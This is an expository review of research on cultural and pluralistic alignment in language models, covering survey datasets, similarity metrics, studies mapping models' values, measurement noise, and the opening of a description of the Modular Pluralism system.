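# Representing many cultures in large language models: regional expert models, arbitrating agents and merged experts

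## What it means for a model to represent many cultures

People in very different societies now ask the same few large language models questions. Some of those questions have no agreed answer because the people asking hold different values. Cultural alignment is how closely a model's answers match the values or norms of people in a specified cultural group. Pluralistic alignment is the broader aim of making a model serve people with different values, instead of fitting it to one averaged preference.

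One survey question shows the difficulty. Freedom and equality both matter to most people, but which matters more if you have to choose? In the United States file of the World Values Survey (2024), an international survey of values that researchers repeat every few years, 76 per cent of 2,596 respondents chose freedom and 23.1 per cent chose equality. The survey's file for Türkiye has 41.2 per cent for freedom and 56.1 per cent for equality. It would be easy to read this as the West against the rest, except that the survey's Nigerian file looks much like the American one, at 71.1 to 28.1. In the survey's Dutch file, 69.1 per cent chose freedom, 18.7 per cent chose equality and another 6.9 per cent said they did not know. (All of these are raw counts of interviews, without weights to match each population, so small gaps between countries mean little.)

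### What would a good answer be?

A chatbot asked the freedom-or-equality question could explain both positions, answer as a typical Turk would if the user asks for that, or choose "freedom" about as often as people in some population do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) gave these three behaviours the names and definitions that most later work uses.

Overton pluralism takes its name from the "Overton window", political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, which together make up the window. Here that means the case for freedom, the case for equality, and probably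 also the view that nobody should have to rank them. The approach needs long replies, and someone has to decide what falls inside the window. A badly drawn window produces false balance, in which a fringe view gets the same space as a common one.

Under steerable pluralism, the model receives a question and an attribute, such as a culture, a philosophy or a single value, and its reply should faithfully reflect that attribute. If asked to answer from a Turkish point of view, it should lean towards equality. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite stereotypes. For example, a model that answers "equality" every time Türkiye comes up leaves out the 41 per cent in the figures above who chose freedom.

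A model is distributionally pluralistic for a given population if it is as likely to give each answer as a member of that population is. A model matched to the American sample would answer "freedom" about 76% of the time. This is useful to a researcher who wants to simulate a survey, but less useful to a single user, who gets one answer and may never learn of the other. Such a model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

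Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to meet all three definitions at once, and work on culture does not fit neatly under any one of them. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies cultural alignment as steerable pluralism, yet lists GlobalOpinionQA, a test set used for many cultural systems, as a benchmark for distributional pluralism. The two are compatible when the model is steered towards a particular country. If a prompt names Türkiye, for example, researchers can check whether the model's answers have the same distribution as Turkish people's answers.

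Anyone who claims success also has to say whose answers the model should match. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat this as a separate choice between a whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup. They show why it matters with an invented example in which two groups of equal size choose option A with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model gives 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The model's overall answer of 50–50 is correct, but its answer for each group is off by 0.6. Whether a country is itself too coarse a unit is disputed. Wu and Bodhwani also sorted 29 papers by aim and by target. Ten tested distributional pluralism by country or region, and seven tested steerable pluralism that way. They found no eligible paper that tested Overton pluralism at the level of a country.

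### How training puts values into a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, often billions of numbers that turn the text so far into a probability for each possible next word. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well. Sorensen and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the standard measure of prediction error, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often writers choose each continuation. If seven writers in ten finish a sentence one way and three finish it another, the best probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. Pretraining therefore already moves a model towards distributional pluralism, but it matches the population that wrote the text.

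Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the dataset consists of prompts with good replies. Preference training uses judgements about which replies are better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's replies. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict those ratings, then train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, making the preferred reply more likely relative to the other.

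Neither method aims to preserve a 70–30 split. RLHF in its usual form fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement among raters as noise. Sorensen and colleagues tested several models before and after this kind of training, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (explained below), where zero is a perfect match. For the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2, the distance rose from 0.40 to 0.55 for Japanese survey answers and from 0.37 to 0.53 for American ones. GPT-3 hardly changed on the same questions (0.42 to 0.43 for Japan), but the researchers could not confirm that they had a true before-and-after pair. These are old models, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones.

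Preference training can also teach cultural differences, provided the comparisons contain them. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) built such comparisons from survey records. A language model received one respondent's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions, then wrote a realistic dilemma, a reply that fits the respondent's answers and a plausible reply that goes against them. A second step expanded both replies to the length of normal chatbot output. This produced about 500,000 comparisons from 2,000 respondents in 20 countries. The synthetic replies kept most, but not all, of the information about a respondent's country. A simple classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89.4 per cent of the time using the raw survey answers and 78.0 per cent of the time using the synthetic replies, compared with 20 per cent by chance.

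The simplest way to train a model on data from many cultures is joint fine-tuning, which pools all the data and trains one set of weights on it. This risks interference, in which training on one culture's data moves the shared weights away from values that fit another culture's data. If a model is trained on equal numbers of the American and Turkish answers above, with the country left out, its lowest-error prediction is the midpoint, about 59 per cent for freedom, which describes neither country. If each example names its country, the same weights can in principle learn 76 per cent for one country and 41 per cent for the other. Joint fine-tuning therefore risks averaging but does not make it inevitable, and whether it happens in practice is an empirical question.

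The alternatives keep some weights separate. An expert is a model, or a set of weights inside a model, that specialises in one group or region. Training a full copy of a large model for every culture is expensive, so many systems use adapters, which are small trainable additions to a model whose original weights stay frozen. LoRA, the usual type, adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the adapter adds 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 per cent as many.

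Once the experts exist, something has to combine them. Model merging turns the weights of separately trained models into one model, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number. The mixture is then fixed for every user and every question. Averaging two models' weights also does not average their answers, because the calculations in between are not linear, so only a test can show what a merged model will do. In a mixture of experts, the blocks of weights stay separate inside the network, and a small component called the router (or gate) computes how much each contributes:

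$$\text{output}(x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,E_k(x)$$

Here $E_k(x)$ is the output of expert $k$, and $g_k(x)$ is the share the router gives that expert for input $x$. *CuMA* (2026) is a system of this type. Its experts are adapters, and its router takes the user's demographic profile into account.

### The data

Most of the evidence traces back to the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 under the political scientist Ronald Inglehart and has since run in more than 120 societies. Its seventh wave included 259 core questions, asked in each country's official languages. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) describes the samples as random and representative of adults.

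*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset created at the AI company Anthropic. It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and 2,203 from the international polls of the Pew Research Center, an American research organisation. For each question and country, it gives the share of respondents who chose each option, but not individual respondents' answers.

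*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) keeps each individual's answers. It turns the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, with 94,728 participants from 64 countries or territories, into more than 20 million examples, each pairing a person's demographic attributes and a question with the rating that person gave. It drops "don't know" and "no answer" as missing data. It splits training and test examples by person, so the same questions appear in both. A model trained on this dataset can therefore do well on the test by learning how people usually answer each question, without learning anything that would carry over to a new question. GlobalOpinionQA draws on the same wave, so training on one dataset and testing on the other does not fully remove the problem.

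*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) instead records how people react to what models write. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies from 1 to 100. Each rating is linked to a profile of the rater. Kirk and colleagues recruited only English speakers and acknowledge that the sample leans White, Western and educated. Agarwal and colleagues put the share from Britain and the United States at over 40 per cent.

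How far any survey can reveal the values of a model is a harder question, which these datasets leave open.

### Scoring an answer

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the model picks the right option. For questions about values, the right option is usually defined as either the most common answer in a country or the answer a particular respondent gave. *Cultural Palette* (2024) describes a system with a separate model for each of five continents, and reports a run on the freedom-or-equality question for New Zealand. The African and Asian models chose equality, the American and Oceanian models chose freedom, and the European model called the choice a false dichotomy and picked "don't know". The system settled on freedom, which counts as correct because 67 per cent of New Zealand's respondents had chosen it. The score would have been the same if 51 or 99 per cent had.

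Scoring against individual respondents does not help much, because accuracy favours a model that always gives the majority answer over one that reproduces the spread of answers. A model that always answers "freedom" for the American sample is right 76 per cent of the time. A model that answers "freedom" at random in 76 per cent of cases and "equality" in the rest matches the sample almost perfectly, but it agrees with a randomly chosen respondent only about 63 per cent of the time (0.76² + 0.23²). Some papers add macro-F1, which scores each possible answer separately and averages the results, so that a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

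The other two measures compare whole distributions. Jensen–Shannon divergence starts from the midpoint of the two. If the model's distribution is $P$ and the country's is $Q$, then $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$ and

$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac12\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{M(y)} + \tfrac12\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. Its square root is the Jensen–Shannon distance. Papers usually report similarity, which is 1 minus either the divergence or the distance, so that higher scores are better.

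Suppose the model splits its answers (0.7, 0.3) and the country splits (0.5, 0.5). The midpoint is (0.6, 0.4). The first sum is 0.0216 and the second is 0.0204, and their average gives a divergence of about 0.021 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. One minus the divergence is 0.979. The distance is √0.021, or about 0.145, and one minus the distance is 0.855. Using base-2 logarithms would change both figures. The second row below adds a much worse model, which gives almost no weight to the answer that half the country chose.

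| Model's answer, where the country is (0.5, 0.5) | 1 − divergence, natural log | 1 − distance, natural log | 1 − divergence, base 2 | 1 − distance, base 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.3) | 0.979 | 0.855 | 0.970 | 0.826 |
| (0.95, 0.05) | 0.858 | 0.623 | 0.795 | 0.547 |

With natural logarithms, the bad model scores 0.858 by the first formula and the fairly good one 0.855 by the second. Papers use both formulas (Durmus and colleagues use one minus the distance), so readers cannot directly compare similarity scores from different papers. Wu and Bodhwani ask authors to state which quantity they report, which logarithm base they use and how they obtained the model's distribution. The method matters because the probabilities a model assigns to the options, the answers it gives over repeated runs and the percentages it reports when asked are different quantities.

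Jensen–Shannon scores ignore the order of the options. If everyone in a country answers 1 on a scale from 1 to 10, a model that always answers 2 and a model that always answers 10 get the same, worst possible score. For this reason Zhao and colleagues prefer the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein-1 distance). If each distribution is a pile of earth along the scale, the distance is the amount of earth that has to be moved to turn one pile into the other, multiplied by how far it moves. The scale is shrunk to run from 0 to 1, so the model that answers 2 is off by 0.11 and the model that answers 10 is off by 1. In the two-option example, 0.2 of the earth crosses the whole scale, for a distance of 0.2. Lower is better, the reverse of similarity. The measure makes sense only when the options have an order, and "don't know" has no position in that order.

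A baseline that spreads its answers evenly over the scale contains no information about any culture, yet it can also have a low distance. When Zhao and colleagues tested four models, the two smallest did worse than this baseline. Reports of an earth mover's distance should therefore include such a baseline for comparison.

### Where the cultures come together

A system can combine cultures in its training data, in its weights, or in text that models pass to one another. Joint fine-tuning combines them in the data. Training settles any conflicts between them, and afterwards no separate part of the model can be identified as, say, Turkish. Merging and mixtures of experts combine cultures in the weights, so developers can train or replace a Turkish expert separately, though its contribution to a given answer is still hard to identify. In Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system, small models trained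 on particular communities write comments for a larger model, and anyone can read what each contributed. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) counts the extra summarising model this requires as a drawback, and instead trains a single small model to set out several views. Some methods combine these approaches, as *Cultural Palette* does by both merging weights and passing drafts between models. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their comparisons should be used to train one model that is told the country or a separate adapter for each country. Wu and Bodhwani caution that when a system combines finished outputs, no weighting can recover a view missing from all of them. They also caution that the effect of equal weights depends on how the designer divides the communities. If the designer splits one community's model into two, that community gains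 influence even though its members' views are the same.

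## Which cultures models reflect, and how far surveys can show it

The case for building cultural experts starts from the claim that ordinary models already lean towards some societies' values. Durmus and colleagues provided early evidence in 2023, when they found that a model's default survey answers were most like those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. Gaps remained when they told the model to answer for a particular country. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) compared four models with survey respondents in Egypt and the United States. On a lenient score, which gives credit for near misses, all four were closer to the Americans (59.1 against 47.2 on average). On a strict score, AceGPT, a model adapted for Arabic, was slightly closer to the Egyptians (29.7 against 27.7).

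### Placing models on a map of values

Much of the later work uses the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places each society on two axes. The horizontal axis runs from survival values to self-expression values. People near the survival end put economic and physical security first. They also tend to be less happy, to be warier of strangers, to be unwilling to sign a petition and to think homosexuality is never justifiable. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People near the traditional end consider God very important, think children should learn faith and obedience more than independence, believe abortion is never justifiable, and have more national pride and respect for authority.

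The map is based entirely on ten survey questions. Researchers average each country's answers to each question, put the ten averages on a common scale and apply principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that capture most of the variation between countries. The first two sums, rescaled, are the country's coordinates on the map. To place a model, researchers apply the same calculation to its ten answers.

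Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this for five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, and 107 countries and territories. (The final version appeared in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024.) They asked in English and told each model to answer as an average human being, using ten variants of that phrase for every model except GPT-3. On the map, GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 units away) and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models leaned towards self-expression, but they agreed much less on the other axis.

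*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, August 2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models and the 88 countries that had complete data. Two models had no position because they refused some questions. Llama 3.1-8B did not answer on homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT did not answer on national pride.

| Model | Developed in | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational |
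|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | −1.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | −1.16 |
| Mistral-7B | Europe | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | −0.60 |
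| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |

All ten models with a position are in the self-expressive half, and their average (2.97, 0.59) is only 0.39 units from the GPT position that Tao and colleagues reported. Nguyen and Ahmad describe this as a replication of the Western lean, but it is a replication on only one axis. On the secular-traditional axis, six models fall on the secular side and four on the traditional side, with a range of almost six units. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, from the same developer, are about 3.1 units apart, almost the distance Tao and colleagues found between GPT-4o and Ghana. The group can fairly be described as self-expressive, but not as resembling any particular Western country.

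### Advice instead of questionnaires

People more often ask chatbots what to do about their parents than ask them to rate the importance of God from 1 to 10. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) wrote ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and challenging a manager, and framed them for users from ten countries. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version) responded to the dilemmas, and two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from these scores the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, rescaled to run from 1 to 5.

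The replies were on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figure. The gap was 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The country with the largest gap was Nigeria and the topic with the largest gap was a woman's career after marriage, both at 1.85. On challenging a manager, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey answers (−0.26). Japan was the only country for which the replies were less individualist than the survey figure (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of Japanese people as group-minded.

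The size of these gaps means little, because the subtraction treats two different measures as if they were on one scale. A judge's score of 4 for advice about an arranged marriage has no natural equivalent in a nation's average view of divorce. The two judges also agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575). The Japanese result may also have a simpler explanation. Japan has the most individualist survey figure of the ten countries, so a model that gave everybody the same moderately individualist advice would look too individualist for Nigeria and not individualist enough for Japan. The study does find a lean in the same general direction as the map results, using a different method and newer models.

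It also tested the effect of the prompt's language separately from that of a sentence such as "I am from India". With the country stated, switching from English to the user's own language made Claude's advice a little more collectivist and Gemini's a little more individualist, by about 0.14 points each. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. So writing in Hindi is not a dependable way to ask for Indian values. *Clash of Languages* (November 2026), a study of political neutrality in 16 languages, found a similar result. The prompt's language changed where models stood on a topic, but no language leaned consistently in one direction across topics. The study also grouped languages by these patterns, and the groups hardly matched the political scientist Samuel Huntington's division of the world into civilisations. Across 330 versions of the analysis, the median agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance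 and 1 is a perfect match.

### The countries models choose when nobody names one

A model can also favour a society by using it as the example. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote open questions on 66 topics, from etiquette and food to law and public health, and removed accidental references to places. They gave eight models 31,680 prompts in 24 languages, then had GPT-4o-mini list up to five countries mentioned in each reply.

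In 22 of the 24 languages, between 48 and 83 per cent of the references in models' replies were to countries where the language is official; the figure was 31 per cent for English and 36 per cent for Russian. The "obsession" with Japan appears only after the researchers exclude these references. In English, that leaves 2,893 references to Japan and 367 to China, but it also removes the United States, Britain and India from the count. The fairer comparison between Japan and the United States uses the 22 languages other than English and Japanese. By the study's counts, each country led in 11 of them. Japan was ahead overall because it led in languages such as Chinese, Russian, Spanish and French, where models mentioned foreign countries more often.

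Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared base models, which have only been through pretraining, with instruction-tuned versions of the same models to find out when the pattern arises. They tested only in English. Their main measure was normalised entropy, which is 1 when a model's references are spread evenly over countries and falls towards 0 as they concentrate on a few.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | Final version |
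|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.79 | – | 0.65 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.81 | – | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.66 | – | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.70 | – | 0.71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

The paper's text reports that entropy fell for every model, but its figures show a slight rise for Gemma-2-9B and a clear fall for the others. OLMo's developers release its intermediate versions, which show that the fall came during supervised fine-tuning and that later training reversed at most part of it. Most of the tuned models named more countries than before tuning (Llama-3.1-70B went from 117 to 174), but their answers were more concentrated on the most frequent ones. Base models can only continue a text, so the researchers had to turn the questions into sentences for them to complete. Some of the difference between base and tuned models may come simply from answering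 in a chatbot's style.

### What this does to the training-data story

The usual explanation for the Western lean is that the training text is mostly Western, and two studies give this some support. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* linked 44 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o's ability to reflect a society's values to the amount of digital material in that society's main language. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues found that models named a wider range of countries in languages with more web text (a rank correlation of 0.84).

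The amount of text does not explain Japan's prominence in the replies, though. Japanese makes up 5.2 per cent of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, while Russian makes up 6.1 per cent and German 6.0 per cent, yet Russia and Germany are far less prominent. Perhaps what matters is how often people write about a country as an example of "culture", in any language, but nobody in these studies measured that. The amount of text also does not explain why concentration rises during fine-tuning, when models are trained on comparatively little new text. For values, Tao and colleagues similarly suggested that human feedback, introduced with GPT-3.5, might account for that model's more secular answers. They could not test the idea because OpenAI had not published enough about the training.

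The Qwen models and Yi are all in the self-expressive half of the map, not near China, where we would expect them if the language of the training text decided a model's values. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) did find a difference by developer's region, with Western models giving priority to "autonomy" and Chinese models to "harmony". Both results can be true, because a model may rank harmony highly and still rate homosexuality as justifiable, and only the second affects its position on the map. Anyone who claims that Chinese models do, or do not, share the Western lean therefore has to specify which values they mean.

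The Japanese case also shows why salience, knowledge and values need separate tests. A model might mention the tea ceremony whenever someone asks about hospitality, describe it accurately, and still advise a user in Osaka to put personal wishes before the family's. Frequent mentions of Japan are evidence only of salience. Getting the model to name a wider range of countries would not by itself change its advice.

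### Asking the same thing in another way

Most studies of models' values assume that a model has a cultural position and that a questionnaire can find it. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested this assumption in *Randomness, Not Representation*, using GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They split it into stability, extrapolability and steerability.

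Stability means the result does not depend on trivial features of the test. Khan and colleagues took 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and reversed the order of the options, or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also looked for preferences that models do not state outright. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in pairs with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist, and the five models rated them. There were 100 pairs for each of six dimensions from the work of Geert Hofstede, a social psychologist who compared national cultures. The researchers then varied whether a model saw the letters together or separately, whether it had to give reasons, how many points the rating scale had, and whether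 it played a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Of the 24 combinations of dimension and change, 14 made a statistically significant difference. Asking for reasons moved the preference between long-term and short-term orientation by 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, yet it moved attitudes to hierarchy by only 0.015. (It is debatable how much a taste in cover letters says about cultural values. A letter in a "short-term" tone may just be a worse letter.)

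Survey results also depend on how researchers draw answers from a model. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) put 143 World Values Survey questions to four models of seven to nine billion weights. With step-by-step reasoning and repeated random sampling, a Mistral model's mean squared difference from American answers was 0.022, comparable to the difference between two Western countries. When Libovický always took the most likely next word instead, the difference was 0.188, more than twice the largest difference between any two countries in the comparison (0.069, between Germany and Iran).

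At its best average score, the Mistral model matched the average American on each question, but its answers were not correlated with one another the way they are in the American population. People's answers to different questions are correlated to some degree. For example, people who want a larger public role for religion may also be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations and found that the model's pattern was 1.62 away from the American one, while no two countries were more than 0.95 apart. The model's answers were too consistent with one another.

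Some models may also tend to agree with questionnaire items regardless of their content. Psychologists word some items in opposite directions, so that a person who agrees with one kind should disagree with the other. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 questionnaires. Scores on the two kinds of item correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82) but positively in models (0.61 to 0.81).

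Didenko and colleagues' own results are more encouraging, and suggest that comparisons between models are more stable than absolute scores. They gave 20 models 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action, and measured how often a model chose the secular or self-expressive one. Models chose it 80 per cent of the time when judging someone else's behaviour, but 57 per cent when acting as an agent. The ranking of the models still agreed better than chance across roles, topics, two languages and two sampling temperatures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, although models in the middle could move by 9 to 14 places.

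Didenko and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, and the secular or self-expressive choice came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could classify it automatically. A model that tended to choose the second option would get a high score under every condition, and its rank would look stable. They acknowledge this risk and plan a run with the order balanced. They also did not test rewordings of the prompt.

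### From a few values to a whole culture

Extrapolability is the assumption that agreement with a culture on a few issues predicts agreement on the rest. Khan and colleagues tested it with a 24-question survey of Hofstede's six dimensions. They divided 65 countries among the five models, had each model answer for its share, and sorted the countries into clusters with similar scores. Then they re-sorted them using every smaller set of dimensions and checked how well the clusters matched those from all six. The match was close to chance with one or two dimensions and passed 0.8 (where 1 is perfect) only with most of them. It was bound to rise as the smaller set approached the full one.

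Human answers behaved in much the same way. The failure therefore has less to do with language models than with the assumption that a nation's culture is a single thing that a few questions can sample. It still matters for the systems in later sections, because a model that matches Nigerians on ten questions about religion may not match them on work or politics.

### Telling a model whom to represent

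Steerability is the assumption that a prompt can make a model represent a given culture. Tao and colleagues found that this partly worked. When they told GPT-4o that it was an average person born and living in a particular country, its mean distance from the countries fell from 2.42 to 1.57, and it moved closer to 71 per cent of them. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. For Finland, which GPT-4o had matched almost exactly without the prompt, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43.

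Khan and colleagues set a harder standard. They steered the models towards 15 countries on the 180 questions and compared the distance between a model and a country with the distance between two countries. With a published prompt, the first distance was 6.14 times the second. With a prompt that a program had optimised on half of the questions, it was still 1.94 times the second. On this evidence, the answers of a randomly chosen foreign country are closer to those of a country such as Nigeria than the answers of a model told to be Nigerian.

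The ratio probably overstates the failure. Each human point summarises a whole national sample, while each model point comes from one answer per question (three near-identical runs, averaged). Averages over large groups tend to sit closer together than single answers do. A randomly chosen Nigerian might also be further from the Nigerian average than the German average is. A fairer test would sample each model many times, as Libovický recommends, and compare the distribution of its answers with the human distribution. Even so, Tao and colleagues' results support only the claim that the models are closer than before, not that they are close enough to stand in for a population.

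In Khan and colleagues' final example, the result depended on whether the model could give a neutral answer. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had made GPT-4o choose between saving lives in different countries and concluded that it valued some nationalities above others. When Khan and colleagues offered four answers with no neutral one, they also found a hierarchy. When they added "no preference", GPT-4o chose it every time, for all 11 countries. The neutral answer may not be the true one, since a model can use it to avoid a trade-off that it would have to make in practice, so reporting either result alone would be misleading.

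### How much of a position is noise?

Nguyen and Ahmad tried to put a number on the problem. For each model $m$ and question $q$, they measured two kinds of noise. The first, $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$, is the standard deviation of the answers when the same prompt runs ten times with different random seeds. The second, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$, is the standard deviation over 30 versions of the instructions: ten descriptions of the respondent in each of a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. They compared the sum with $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$, the standard deviation of the models' average answers to that question:

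$$\text{NSR}(m,q) = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q) + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

When this noise-to-signal ratio is above 1, the variation within one model exceeds the typical difference between models. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 pairs of model and question that the researchers could score (42 per cent). The median was 0.87 and the highest was 5.56. GPT-4o had a ratio above 1 on six of its ten questions, GPT-4o-mini on two, and Qwen2.5-3B on none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had one, but its ratios are minimum estimates because the researchers could not vary its random seed. Changing the tone alone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map.

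The count of 49 depends on adding the two kinds of noise. If both are 0.6 and the signal is 1, the total noise is 1.2, which exceeds the signal, so the measurement fails. Independent sources of noise normally combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.85, so the measurement would pass. Nguyen and Ahmad call adding them conservative because it puts an upper bound on the noise, but it also makes measurements more likely to fail, so it is the less cautious choice when claiming that they do. The true count would be somewhat lower.

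The word "culture" in $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ can also mislead, because the term measures how much models differ from one another and contains nothing about countries. Suppose every model rates the justifiability of homosexuality at 9 or 10, and the average in some country is 2. The models are clearly far from that country, yet the signal in the formula is tiny, so a little noise is enough to fail the question. A high ratio therefore means that the question cannot distinguish the models from one another, though it may still show a lean they share. So a finding about the whole group can hold even when the positions of individual models are unreliable.

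### What a sound evaluation needs

The evidence best supports the broad conclusion that models from several countries, when asked in English, give self-expressive answers to the map's ten questions, and that newer models give more individualist advice than local survey answers would suggest. The claim that GPT-4o is closest to Finland is far too precise, as are most rankings of models by cultural closeness unless they hold across several wordings. Training data remains a reasonable explanation, but these studies cannot confirm it. Nguyen and Ahmad used only English prompts, so the Chinese models might answer differently in Chinese.

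A more trustworthy test would vary the wording, the tone and the order of the options, and its designers would fix those variations before seeing any results. To ensure this, Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish the plan in advance. The test would also repeat each question far more often than most earlier studies, which took between one and ten samples. Libovický found that about 100 samples per question gave stable averages and that full distributions needed several hundred. Researchers should then report a range instead of a single point on the map.

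Studies should report refusals separately, because leaving them out removes the questions on which societies differ most. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also make the results noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad first softened the question about the importance of God because AceGPT would not always answer it. AceGPT's median noise ratio was 1.45 with the softened question and 0.95 after they restored the survey's wording.

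Evaluations also need to compare scores with differences between human populations, such as the distance between neighbouring countries on the same questions. They need to include at least one check on how answers fit together and to examine the model's behaviour. Didenko and colleagues cite a study of open-weight models in which the median correlation between the values a model reported on a questionnaire and those in its free-text replies to described situations was 0.04, or almost none. Improving only a cultural system's questionnaire answers may therefore leave its conversations with users unchanged.

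Most of the systems in the following sections are reported to outperform a baseline on the same questions. Such a gain is easier to establish than an absolute position, because a prompt's wording can shift both systems' results in the same direction and leave the difference between them intact. But the wording may help one system more than the other, so a gain of a few points with a single prompt format is weak evidence until someone tests a second format.

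## Modular Pluralism: small community models advising a large one

The companies behind the most popular chatbots let outsiders query their models but not retrain them. If such a model represents a community badly, only its developer can retrain it, which is expensive. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving the large model unchanged and adding several small models, each trained on one community's writing. The small models comment on the user's question, and the large model uses their comments to answer. Many later systems borrow this design or use it as a baseline.

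### Making a community model

Each adviser starts as Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with about seven billion weights. The researchers add a LoRA adapter and train it on one community's texts in a single pass. The training task is next-word prediction, so it requires a large enough body of the community's own text but no ratings or example answers.

The six default communities are left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news media, and the same three leanings on Reddit. Most of the text from these sources is American, so the standard version of Modular Pluralism represents American political camps rather than the world's cultures. Most of the published results come from this version.

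It is also unclear how much the six advisers differ. The appendix to *Modular Pluralism* prints their comments on putting an injured animal out of its misery. All six accept it in some circumstances, and none takes a recognisably left-wing or right-wing line. The strongest objection, that humans have no right to decide when an animal's life should end, came from the large model. The question may not be partisan, but one training pass at a very low learning rate (one millionth) may also have left the advisers close to their common starting point.

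### Three ways to use the comments

The system has a separate procedure for each of the three kinds of pluralism. For Overton pluralism, it puts all six comments into one prompt with the question, and the large model writes a summary. One test question was about taking down 4chan, an anonymous web forum known for hate speech. The comments mentioned free speech, the rights of private platforms and the danger of driving users somewhere more hidden, and the summary included all three points.

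For steerable pluralism, the large model picks the comment that best reflects the requested attribute and bases its answer on that comment alone.

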